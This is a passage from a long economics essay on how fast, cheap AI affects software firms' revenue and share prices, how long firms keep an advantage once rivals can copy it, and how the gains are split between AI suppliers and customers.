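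The recovery is weak evidence for the same reason. According to CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, the median share price of 49 software companies rose 45 per cent between the end of June and early October. Most of that rise came from investors changing their minds again, since the price they paid for each dollar of expected profit rose 32 per cent while profits per share rose only 8 per cent.

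### Revenue has held up so far

Company results are better evidence, and the first ones went against the fear. By late August, 13 S&P 500 software companies had reported their latest quarter. They beat forecasts by 10 per cent on average, and only one fell short on revenue, according to 财联社.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, is a useful test because it charges per seat and its shares fell a long way. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 31 October, up 13 per cent. In the same quarter of 2025, before the sell-off, revenue grew by 9 per cent, according to Salesforce (2025). However, $470 million of the new revenue came from Informatica, a data company that Salesforce bought between the two quarters. Without it, revenue grew by 8 to 9 per cent, about the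 same as a year earlier.

The results in Salesforce (2026), the company's August release, need a similar correction. Subscription and support revenue rose 12 per cent, but only about 7 per cent without Informatica. So Salesforce's own business has neither collapsed nor clearly benefited from AI.

In December, Salesforce forecast growth of only 8 to 10 per cent for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10 per cent after hours, as Wheatley reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Much of the expected slowdown probably has nothing to do with AI, because the year-earlier quarter also included Informatica for most of its length. Investors had still expected more, and Salesforce also forecast that contracted revenue due within a year would grow by 9 per cent, when analysts expected 11 per cent.

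ServiceNow, whose software handles requests and routine processes inside large companies, grew faster, but its shares fell further, by more than 24 per cent. Its revenue rose 20.5 per cent in the third quarter. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* reports that investors worried about contracted revenue, which the company expected to grow by 18.5 per cent in the next quarter instead of 20.5. Shares in Workday, Salesforce and other software companies fell the same day. ServiceNow also forecast subscription growth of 21.5 per cent and raised its target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

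Profits look worse than revenue. ServiceNow's net profit fell 45 per cent, and its operating margin dropped from 17 to 9.5 per cent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this to the cost of acquisitions. Salesforce's free cash flow, the cash left after running and equipping the business, fell by a third to $1.5 billion. The company closed or announced acquisitions of about $11.9 billion during the quarter and just after it. If established companies have to buy newcomers to keep their customers, AI may be costing them money that revenue figures don't show. But both companies bought other firms long before 2026, so their results don't show how much of this spending AI caused.

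### Do the new programs find users?

When code is cheap to write, more people can sell software, but buyers have no more time to try it. Suppose businesses hold 10 million subscriptions to one type of software, divided among 1,000 programs, for an average of 10,000 each. If the number of programs rises tenfold and businesses buy no more than before, the average falls to 1,000. A new seller still has to find customers and win their trust, and AI may not lower the cost of doing so by much.

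A count of new apps, websites or code projects is therefore a poor guide to competition, since many of them may have no users. It also misses much of the change, because programs like the accountant's matching program never appear in an app store. Even inside firms, more code doesn't always lead to more releases, as the Faros records showed.

A stronger sign is that someone pays for a newcomer's product. Salesforce paid $3.6 billion for Fin, a start-up that automates customer service, and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which works in the same field. Some new products have found users, or at least a buyer who thinks they will. The deals also suggest that an established company can sometimes buy a competitor and make it one of its own products, if it pays enough. But two successes are little evidence of how many other newcomers failed.

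Among newcomers, AI companies have the easiest access to customers. Anthropic could offer its legal tool to Claude's existing users. But it also needs the established companies. On 24 February, three weeks after the crash in Thomson Reuters shares, Anthropic announced that Claude Cowork would connect directly to DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce. The Law Gazette reports that the chief executive of Thomson Reuters joined a customer panel at the event, and that Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's tools to rebuild its own legal agent.

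### The case for the established companies

Those who think the fear was wrong argue that code was only part of what software companies sold. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) calls the sell-off a misguided panic that hurt resilient companies. The defenders' best argument is that a company keeps its customer list or its accounts in one program that all its others rely on, and replacing that program is costly. The firm has to move the data, check that nothing went missing, repair every connected program and satisfy its auditors. Klein and Wieczorek accept this, though they otherwise expect large software suites to break up. They expect agents to do little more than assist at the margins of core ledgers, where a single wrong entry matters.

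Software companies can also sell control over what AI may do. Salesforce's new plug-in for ChatGPT keeps a customer's existing permissions and approval rules. ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, said that "Every business and industry needs a harness for AI" (EconoTimes, *ServiceNow Finance Chief Urges Companies to Set Rules for AI Use*, 2026). Her company sells such a harness, but customers have their own reason to want one, given the error-cost argument. They may also prefer a supplier that answers the phone when something breaks and can show a regulator how it protects their data.

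Revenue at Salesforce and ServiceNow fits this case, but share prices fit it less well. Intuit's shares have lost 58 per cent, even though it should be among the best protected companies because its tax and accounting software holds years of customers' records and has to follow detailed rules. One possible explanation is that regulation protects Intuit only while customers need its software to comply, and they can instead give a model their documents and ask it to do their taxes, without building a replacement.

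The companies with the clearest gains sell products that AI makes more necessary, because more code and more agents mean more to run and protect. CFi.CN reports that revenue growth sped up by 4.3 percentage points at companies selling infrastructure software, the programs that other programs run on, and by 2.1 points at security companies. Jose attributes the rise in security shares to heavy spending on protection in the age of AI. Shares in companies that sell applications to office workers recovered less.

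The seats are harder to judge. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, told analysts in December that they were "durable" and that customers were signing longer contracts. Before the sell-off, Salesforce was losing about 8 per cent of its revenue to departing customers, according to the automated summary in MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If the fear is coming true, this rate should rise, or customers should renew for fewer seats at lower prices.

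Longer contracts also delay evidence that customers are leaving. If contracts run for three years, only a third of customers can leave in any one year. Even if 30 per cent of that third did so, the seller would lose only 10 per cent of its existing revenue that year, and price rises and new products could hide part of the loss. Many of the contracts behind the 2026 results were signed before Anthropic released its plug-ins. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, whom Jose quotes, expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centers could make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software firms.

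## Does a firm with fast AI keep its advantage once rivals copy it?

A firm that finds a cheaper or quicker way to work earns extra profit until its rivals copy it. The time they take to catch up is called the imitation lag. Critics of the idea that speed gives firms an advantage argue that every rival can rent the same fast models, so the lag will be short and the profit small.

### What a head start is worth

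Suppose every firm in an industry makes a product for $100 a unit, and competition keeps the price close to that. One firm reorganizes its work around fast AI and cuts its cost to $60. It sells a million units a year at just under $100 and earns about $40 million a year. Once its rivals have made the same change, they compete the price down towards $60 and the profit disappears. So

profit from the head start = cost saving per unit × units per year × imitation lag in years

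| Rivals catch up after | Profit from the head start |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $120 million |
| 18 months | $60 million |
| 6 months | $20 million |
| 1 month | $3.3 million |
| 1 week | $0.8 million |

If the firm spent $10 million on the improvement, it needs a head start of at least three months to get its money back. If rivals copy it after one month, the firm loses $6.7 million and would have done better to wait and copy somebody else. If AI cuts the cost to $1 million, a head start of nine days is enough.

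Rivals can be slow to copy a firm because they can't yet buy the AI it uses. OpenAI promoted Ultrafast as "turning speed into a competitive advantage", but its selected customers had the service to themselves for only about seven weeks before OpenAI began selling a version for a larger model to the public. A selected customer that achieved the whole $40 saving on the first day would have earned about $5.4 million by then. Rivals would still have needed time to work out how to use the speed, which probably takes most firms longer than waiting for access.

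### Which speeds up more, improving or copying?

Fast AI shortens both the time a leader needs to improve and the time its rivals need to copy. If a firm keeps improving, and rivals copy each improvement after a fixed delay, then

number of improvements ahead = imitation lag / time between improvements

In the table below, each improvement saves $5 a unit and the leader sells a million units a year at its rivals' cost.

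| | Time between improvements | Imitation lag | Improvements ahead | Leader's extra profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fast AI | 6 months | 18 months | 3 | $15 million |
| Both three times as fast | 2 months | 6 months | 3 | $15 million |
| Copying speeds up more | 2 months | 2 months | 1 | $5 million |
| Improving speeds up more | 2 months | 12 months | 6 | $30 million |

If the leader and its rivals all become three times as fast, the leader earns exactly what it did before, although costs and prices across the industry fall three times as quickly. This assumes there is always another improvement to make. If the industry runs out of improvements, the rivals catch up completely.

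There is some reason to expect AI to speed up copying more than original development. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends on how much of the work AI does, and a copier can skip much of the work AI can't do. Suppose a firm spends six months finding out what customers want and six months writing the software, while a rival needs one month to study the finished product and five to write its own version. If AI makes writing software ten times as fast, the leader needs 6.6 months and the rival 1.5. The leader's head start therefore shrinks from half of its development cycle to less than a quarter.

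A firm with fast AI is more likely to keep its advantage when AI can't shorten the time rivals need to copy it. For example, a fast model doesn't help a rival that has to repeat a two-year medical trial finish any sooner. Changes inside a firm are also harder to copy than a product on sale, because rivals can't buy them and take them apart.

### Software copied in days

With AI, rivals can already write the code for a copy very quickly. In February 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that one engineer working with an AI model had rebuilt Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in about a week, using tokens that cost about $1,100. By Cloudflare's count, the copy covered 94 per cent of the framework's functions. Vercel, which develops Next.js and earns money by hosting sites made with it, soon found several security flaws in the copy.

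In the same month Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a more ambitious project, in which sixteen copies of Claude wrote a C compiler in about two weeks at a cost of nearly $20,000. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. This one could compile the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, the established free compiler, and it still depended on GCC for a few steps.

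In both projects the original product helped the copier. Cloudflare's engineer could reuse Next.js's public tests, and Carlini's agents could compare their compiler's results with GCC's. A model can work alone for a long time when it has a reliable way to check its answers, and a finished product provides one. Next.js and GCC were also unusually easy to copy because they have public code and thorough documentation, and a rival copying a bank's private risk software would have neither.

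The law may slow some copying. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains a small Python program called chardet, used Claude to rewrite it within days and released the new version under a license with fewer conditions. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the license because Blanchard had worked with the old code for years. Blanchard answered that a software comparison found less than 1.3 per cent similarity between the two versions.

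Copyright protects the text of a program, not what the program does, so a rival may write new code that does the same job. Companies used to keep their programmers away from the original code, an arrangement called a clean room, to prove they had not copied it. An AI model may have been trained on the original code, which makes that harder to prove. Patents and trademarks also give the first firm some protection.

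A rival with a perfect copy of the code still has to get its software approved and sell it, so the first firm keeps part of its advantage. The firm with the $60 cost has an 18-month lead worth $60 million. If rivals need 12 of those months to write software and six to get it approved and sell it, AI that cuts the 12 months to a week reduces the lead's value to about $21 million. Nearly all of that comes from the time rivals need for approval and sales.

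### Looms, power stations and language models

The argument that rivals' investments cancel out is much older than AI. *Warren Buffett's 1985 Shareholder Letter* explains why Berkshire Hathaway closed its textile mills. Managers had often proposed buying machinery to lower costs, and they usually projected better returns than similar spending would earn in Berkshire's very profitable candy and newspaper businesses. But competitors were buying the same kind of machinery, and once enough of them had it, their lower costs led to lower prices throughout the industry. Buffett compared the mills to people at a parade who all stand on tiptoe and see no better.

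Burlington Industries, the largest American textile company, spent about $3 billion on equipment between 1964 and 1985. Its sales rose from $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion but fell after adjusting for inflation, and its shares lost about two thirds of their purchasing power. When Berkshire sold its machinery, looms that had cost $5,000 each in 1981 sold for $26 each as scrap.

Buffett blamed much of these mills' trouble on foreign competitors with far lower wages and on excess capacity in the industry, so speed alone did not ruin them. A firm that rents AI by the token also risks less than one that buys looms, because it can stop paying when the advantage disappears, though it would still lose the margin.

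Buffett also said that a business selling a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price alone, can earn good profits when something fixes prices or capacity is short. Fast AI capacity is short at present, which is one reason a firm with access to it might earn more for a while.

In *IT doesn't matter, part 1*, the business writer Nicholas Carr (2003) extended the argument to computers. He observed that companies had come to treat information technology as strategic because it was powerful and widespread. He thought this was a reason to expect no advantage from it, since a firm gains an edge only from something that rivals can't have or do.

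Carr's *IT doesn't matter, part 2* separates proprietary technology, such as a patented drug, from infrastructure, such as railways and electricity, which is worth far more when everybody shares it. A firm can still gain an edge from infrastructure while the technology is new. Plumb, Burdict and Barnard, America's largest maker of nuts and bolts around 1900, put its factory near the power plant at Niagara Falls when electricity was scarce elsewhere. A few other manufacturers gained by understanding the technology sooner. Most firms used an electric motor to turn the same shafts and gears that steam had turned, but these few put a motor in each machine and did away with the gears.

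Both advantages faded as the grid grew. The number of central power stations rose from 468 in 1889 to 4,364 in 1917, according to Rough Type's *IT doesn’t matter, part 3*. Investment brought prices down, good practice became common knowledge, and builders designed new factories with power outlets throughout. Fast AI looks like electricity in about 1900, when a few customers were close to a power station and many others used electricity to turn their old gears.

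Critics disputed Carr's comparison of IT with railways and electricity. Tom Lord, who commented on Carr's site, argued that once a factory has power there is little more to add, but a firm can keep finding new uses for a customer database. The 2004 reply *Much ado about IT* similarly argues that computing was still changing and was more versatile than railways or electricity had been. Two and a half years after his article, Carr told Information Age that most of his audiences had come to accept his view.

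The objection is reasonable for AI, which has even more uses than a database. But it implies that a firm's advantage comes from how it uses the tool, not from the tool itself, and rivals can copy uses. If a firm invents one new use a year and rivals copy it in a month, the firm is ahead for one month a year.

Jay Barney, one of the three researchers who argued that AI gives no sustained advantage, repeated the argument in 2024 with Martin Reeves of the BCG Henderson Institute. They accept that early users of generative AI have gained in the short term, but they expect every surviving company in an affected industry to adopt it fairly soon. They think the technology is more likely to remove an existing advantage than to create one.

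Barney and Reeves allow one exception. If a firm already has an advantage that rivals can't copy with AI, AI may make that advantage more valuable. For example, a translation firm's reputation might let it charge $10 more per job than its competitors, on 10,000 jobs a year. If AI lowers everybody's prices and the firm gets three times as many jobs, its reputation is worth $300,000 a year instead of $100,000. But if the firm could charge more only because it employed better translators, and an AI model now translates equally well for everyone, it can no longer charge the extra $10.

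The University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* again reports Barney's view that rivals can't copy human creativity. But Carr's example of factories suggests that rivals may still copy creative ways of using AI, since the best way of using electricity spread along with the electricity.

### Competing on time

Speed has been the leading idea in business strategy once before. The consultant George Stalk, who had studied Japanese manufacturers that shortened every stage of designing, making and delivering a product, argued in *Time* (1988) that time had become the strongest new source of advantage. In ordinary factories, each doubling of the volume of one product cut the cost per unit by 15 to 25 per cent, but each doubling of the variety of products raised it by 20 to 35 per cent. Factories that could switch quickly between products avoided much of the added cost of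 variety.

Stalk compared two makers of the same car suspension part. The American company made 10 million parts a year in 11 types, while its Japanese competitor made 3.5 million in 38 types at about half the unit cost. Most of the cost difference came from the staff who planned and coordinated the work, 135 in the American company and seven in the Japanese one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Limits of "Lean"* reports that in the late 1980s, output per worker at firms using Toyota's methods was as much as two or three times that of American and European plants.

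Stalk's best example is the competition between Honda and Yamaha in motorcycles. In 1981 Yamaha announced a factory that would make it the world's largest motorcycle producer, which was then Honda's position. Each company had 60 models. Over the next 18 months Honda introduced or replaced 113 models, while Yamaha managed 37 changes. Yamaha's motorcycles came to look old, its dealers ended up with more than a year's stock, and its president publicly conceded defeat.

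Honda also cut prices and spent heavily on advertising, so speed was not the only reason it won. Still, Yamaha knew what Honda was doing and could not match it for a year and a half. Honda's speed came from the way it organized design and production, which Yamaha could not buy. A firm whose speed comes from a subscription to a fast model has less protection, because its rivals can buy the same subscription.

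Stalk did not expect the advantage to be permanent. In *Competing Against Time* (1990), he and Thomas Hout wrote that a new competitive strategy lasts ten to fifteen years, after which everybody understands it and firms have to find another. In *Competing on capabilities* (1992), Stalk, Evans and Shulman already described time as only one part of a wider change.

In 1993 Stalk returned to the subject with Alan Webber, an editor, in *Japan's Dark Side of Time*, published in the Harvard Business Review. By then the leading Japanese companies had all learned to move fast. Stalk and Webber described a treadmill on which rivals brought out more and more models without getting ahead of one another, and profits suffered. Buffett's mills had followed the same pattern with machinery. *Core-Technology-Based Management*, by consultants at Arthur D. Little, likewise reports that Japanese managers found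 better processes were no longer enough and turned to technology that they alone owned.

BCG, Stalk's old firm, still defends the idea. It noted in a 2013 article that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, was known for giving colleagues copies of the 1990 book. Apple's example fits both views, because Apple combines quick operations with a brand and designs that competitors can't buy.

### Races measured in microseconds

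The best measurements of competition over speed come from stock exchanges. A trader posts a price at which it will buy or sell a share. When news changes the share's value, other traders race to accept the outdated price before the first trader can withdraw it. All of them have the same news, so the fastest wins.

These races were hard to measure because ordinary market data record only successful orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts. In these data, a race is a successful attempt followed closely by one or more failed ones.

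Aquilina and colleagues found about 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, or roughly one a minute. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in those shares. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money. At £2 each, the races in all 100 shares would bring in about £27 million over a year of 250 trading days. They estimate that races in share trading worldwide bring in about $5 billion a year.

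Traders have spent heavily on small gains in speed. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a roughly $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within three years, microwave links had cut it to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*).

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" tracked brief gaps between the prices of two securities that follow the same share index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same. Competition had raised the speed traders needed to capture that profit without eliminating it.

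Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. For example, two equally fast traders might share a prize of $10 million a year, and a faster connection might cost $3 million a year. If neither buys it, each gets $5 million. If one buys it, that trader wins every race and keeps $7 million, and the other gets nothing. So both buy it, spending $6 million between them, and still split the prize evenly, which leaves each with $2 million.

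The public gains very little from the extra speed. The Big Questions' *High Frequency Rentseeking* (2014) gives a deliberately generous estimate of the cable's public benefit. Even if the entire American economy stood still until a trade went through, finishing the trade three thousandths of a second sooner would be worth about $1,500. If a thousandth of the economy were waiting, it would be worth $1.50. The races also raise costs for other investors, because traders who expect to lose some of them post worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

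Most uses of fast AI remain valuable even when rivals have it too. A shop that gets its website back online half an hour sooner gains the sales even if every other shop can do the same. Waste arises when speed is valuable only for getting ahead of somebody else, for example when two companies bid for the same contract and the customer signs with whichever sends a proposal first.

Exchanges could end most of the waste by replacing continuous trading with an auction about once a second, as Budish and colleagues propose. A trader who is a thousandth of a second ahead would then benefit only from news in the last thousandth of a second before each auction, so the lead would be worth a thousandth as much. The same arithmetic applies to customers who choose a supplier once a year. If their choices are spread evenly over the year, a firm that is a month ahead of its rivals has the better product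 for only a twelfth of those choices.

Trading also suggests that the fastest firms can stay ahead. Six firms won 82 per cent of the London races and made up 87 per cent of the losers, so most races were among the same few companies. A study by Baron and others, cited by Aquilina and colleagues, found that relatively faster trading firms earn significantly more. This advantage survived copying because rivals had to keep spending to keep up, and only a few did.

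### Assets that take time to build

In a 1989 article in *Management Science*, Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool gave the standard account of advantages that are hard to copy. They distinguished what a firm can change at once, such as its spending this year, from what it can only build up over time, such as a reputation for reliable work. Rushing that process usually costs more and works less well. Their example is a business student, who would learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even with twice as much of everything except time.

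Buffett's other businesses fit this account. See's Candies, Nebraska Furniture Mart and The Buffalo News together raised their yearly pre-tax profit from $8 million to $72 million over 15 years, with only about $40 million of extra capital. Two newspaper delivery routes in Buffalo were worth more than Berkshire got for all its textile machinery.

Fast AI weakens only some of these protections. A model that writes 14 times as fast can shorten the time needed to build an asset that took years because many steps of thinking or programming had to happen in order, as with a complicated piece of software. Speed does not help a newcomer if the asset took years because customers had to see the firm perform well in good times and bad. The reply therefore holds only for assets that depend on outside events and that customers still care about when the product itself has become cheap.

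### Learning that compounds

An early user of AI may learn faster. Its staff find out which tasks to give the AI, its agents collect records of what worked, and the firm uses both to improve further. If it improves by 2 per cent a month and its rivals by 1 per cent, it will be 27 per cent ahead after two years.

A firm's lead grows only if it improves faster than its rivals. A firm that starts three months earlier but improves at the same 2 per cent a month as everybody else stays about 6 per cent ahead, and rivals can end that lead by copying its present methods without repeating its mistakes. For learning to compound, being ahead has to make the next improvement easier, perhaps because more customers produce more data. The firm also has to keep what it learns to itself. Employees who leave take much of it with them, and AI companies build the most common lessons into the next version of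 their models, which all their customers can use.

### Customers who stay

A firm can also use a temporary cost advantage to win customers it keeps after its lead ends. Suppose the firm with the $60 cost uses a one-month lead to win customers who buy 500,000 units a year, and that switching suppliers again would cost them $5 a unit. Once rivals catch up and charge $60, the firm can charge almost $65 and make about $2.5 million a year from those customers. After 16 months, these earnings exceed the $3.3 million it could have made by keeping its price high during the one-month lead.

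One weakness of this reply is that customers who could move to the firm within a month can probably leave it just as quickly. The reply works best in a new market, where people are choosing their first supplier, or with a product that becomes harder to give up the longer customers use it, such as a customer database.

AI may also make moving cheaper because agents can do much of the transfer, though it will take longer to speed up persuading the auditors.

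### Does the fastest supplier win?

In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) make the strongest claim for speed as an advantage for AI suppliers: "Whoever generates fastest, wins." They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals are fundamentally competing to produce the most tokens per unit of energy, and that everything else, including brand and user base, matters less.

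Their reasoning starts from the limit on a data center's electricity. If one chip produces twice as many tokens per watt as another, a data center using all its available electricity can sell twice as many tokens with the more efficient chip. A rival could give away the less efficient chip and still be the more expensive choice, because the data center's owner would earn half as much revenue. They add that customers find it hard to leave Nvidia because so much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips.

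Speed in this argument mainly means throughput, so a supplier could win by running large batches, even if its service felt slow. The claim is in effect that the cheapest producer wins when power is scarce, which has little bearing on customers who pay for fast answers.

Litowitz and colleagues also argue against a lasting lead. They expect Nvidia's profit margins to shrink as supply catches up with demand, because chips it sold two years ago are still running and compete with the ones it sells today. Its gross margin was still near 75 per cent in 2024, which they attribute to shortages.

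Events in 2026 are evidence against the idea that speed alone decides the market. OpenAI was soon running Ultrafast on Nvidia's chips as well as Cerebras's, so neither chip maker was its only supplier for long. The fastest supplier would win only if customers considered the competing models equally good and competitors could not buy equally fast hardware.

### What has happened to early users

Evidence on firms that used earlier kinds of AI is more favorable than Carr's argument suggests. In a 2024 article in the Journal of Financial Economics, Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson measured how many AI specialists American companies employed during the 2010s. Companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they brought out more new products. The growth was concentrated in already large firms. The researchers found no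 clear gain in productivity, so these firms do not seem to have profited from a lower unit cost, as the firm in the example does.

The large firms may have had better data and more customers to sell new products to, which fits Barney and Reeves' exception. They may also have been better companies in ways the data don't capture. AI specialists were scarce in the 2010s, and a company had to hire them to build its own systems, whereas a competitor can now rent a much more capable model by the token.

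There is a longer record for computers in general. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in the Harvard Business Review in 2008 that the gap between the most and least successful companies had widened since the mid-1990s, most of all in industries that spent heavily on information technology. Companies in those industries also changed places in the rankings more often. A leader could get further ahead but still not stay there for long, as we would expect if companies improved quickly and rivals copied them quickly.

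Nobody has yet published a comparable study of companies that paid for faster versions of the same model. OpenAI's preview of Ultrafast could provide a test, because some applicants with suitable work probably had to wait for capacity. Researchers could compare their sales, prices and profit margins with those of applicants admitted sooner, both before and after the wait ended.

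## Who ends up with the gains?

When rivals copy a cheaper way of working, the first firm loses its extra profit, and most of the saving goes to customers as lower prices. Some can go to the owners of something the whole industry needs and can't quickly get more of, such as chips.

### How a saving reaches customers

Suppose that in the industry where AI cuts the cost of a unit from $100 to $60, customers buy 1 million units a year at $100 and 1.5 million at $60. Once competition has brought the price down to $60, customers save $40 on each of the first million units. Buyers of the extra half million valued them at between $60 and $100, so they gain about $20 on each. In total, customers are $50 million a year better off. The firms are back to an ordinary profit, and their combined sales have fallen from $100 million to $90 million. Company accounts would record the lower sales but not the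 customers' gain, so the industry would appear to have shrunk.

The size of the price cut depends on how many suppliers compete. In a textbook model, n equally good suppliers each decide how much to produce, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Then

share of the saving that reaches customers' prices = n / (n + 1)

A monopolist would cut the price by $20, three suppliers by $30 and nine by $36. If suppliers compete directly on price and have spare capacity, even two can pass on almost all of the cost saving.

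Long contracts and the cost of switching slow this down, and a shortage can stop it. If AI companies already sell every token they can produce, a lower electricity bill raises their profit but doesn't change the price. Software that gets more tokens out of the same chips does lower the price, because the companies have more to sell.

### What innovators have kept

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Profits barely rose when productivity grew faster, so innovators could not have kept much of what new technology saved. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the saving at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20 per cent a year.

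Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 every year from now on. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. If we discount future dollars at 9 per cent a year, the innovator's profits are worth $26 today and the whole saving is worth $1,211. The innovator therefore gets 2.2 per cent of the total, which is Nordhaus's figure.

The figure is an average over half a century, and individual cases differ widely from it. A patented drug can earn its maker much more, while a better way of stacking shelves earns almost nothing. Nordhaus inferred the share from economy-wide statistics, not from individual inventions, and his estimate excludes inventors' wages. ITIF adds in *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* that profits from successes also have to pay for failures. Only 13.8 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval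 in the United States.

### Few AI suppliers, short leads

AI suppliers might keep a larger share of the gains than the average innovator does, because there are few leading suppliers. A training run for a leading model costs between $100 million and $1 billion. Chips are scarce, and the largest companies reserve them years ahead. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take up to 750 megawatts of fast computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028, a deal that press reports valued at more than $10 billion. A newcomer without such contracts has to rent at short notice, which costs more.

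Yet the leaders lose market share quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halved within about twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model with a 60 per cent margin must reach an annual sales rate of about three times its development cost within a month of launch to recover that cost.

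A developer's lead lasts longer than any one model because the developer carries data and methods into the next version. Even so, rivals close 40 to 50 per cent of the gap each year. In the textbook model, three suppliers would together capture a quarter of the saving. If an innovator starts with that share and it shrinks by 45 per cent each year, the innovator ends up with about 4 per cent of the total value, by Nordhaus's arithmetic.

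Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) found that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly a change from two equal suppliers to five. The paper also found that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and attributes this to competition, but the change in trend alone doesn't establish the cause.

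Markets for individual uses of AI are more concentrated than the market as a whole. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues put the concentration index between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming and near 8,000 for translation. But the leader kept changing, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading developers can charge. They are some months behind the best closed models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every closed developer stopped improving its models, open-weight models alone would take about 40 per cent of each developer's share within a year.

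OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching, so customers in the whole market probably switch more slowly. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any month, and most of the others gave over 90 per cent of their work to one model. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which 66 per cent of business users moved to the newest model within months, but only 11 per cent changed supplier to save money.

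### Better models instead of lower bills

Customers have benefited from competition among AI companies mostly through new models. Zhang and colleagues built a price index that holds a model's ability and output speed fixed. It fell by 71 per cent a year, so a service that cost $10 would cost $2.90 a year later. But weighted by use, prices of models already on sale did not fall on average. Buyers moved to newer models, and the average price they paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year.

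Anthropic's accounts fit this. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts on new versions and negotiated discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3.4 per cent of what it would otherwise have been.

Caoui (2025) estimated the dollar value of better chatbots from people's choices between pairs of answers from different models. The benefit to the average user, beyond what they paid, rose by between $37 and $53 a month from 2024 to 2025, or about twice the price of a $20 monthly subscription. More capable models accounted for 61 per cent of the increase. No company's profits include this gain. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how Caoui converts a preference for one answer into money.

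### How much more do people buy?

Suppliers can raise revenue by cutting prices if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity by comparing companies that serve the same open-weight model at different prices, day by day. Their preferred estimate is 1.11. They got 0.55 when they did not account for differences in quality between models, but they consider that figure biased.

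Zhang and colleagues' estimates range from 0.69 to about 2. They distrust the low end, because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price and earn more from fewer tokens. Halving the price would have these effects:

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Demirer and colleagues, unadjusted) | up 46% | down 27% |
| 0.69 (Zhang and colleagues, lowest) | up 61% | down 19% |
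| 1.11 (Demirer and colleagues, preferred) | up 116% | up 8% |
| 2 (Zhang and colleagues, highest) | up 300% | up 100% |

These figures show how customers move between sellers or models. If one seller halves its price, many of its new customers come from competitors, so total demand for tokens should respond less to price cuts. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found demand fairly insensitive to price overall, although some very cheap models attracted a lot of new use.

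Over several years the response could be larger, because firms need time to find uses for cheap tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token use is growing about tenfold a year. If the 71 per cent yearly fall in price explained all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.9. But the fall in price can't explain all of it, because models also became more capable.

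Demirer and colleagues also found that halving the wait for the first token was associated with about 9 per cent more use, a much smaller increase than for halving the price. They found no clear effect of output speed, but heavy use slows a provider down, which could hide an effect. Their data also end before the leading companies began selling the same model at several speeds.

### Where Anthropic's money goes

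Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the clearest view so far of an AI company's finances. Most of these figures come from Nolan, and the last row comes from Sacra, an investment research company.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
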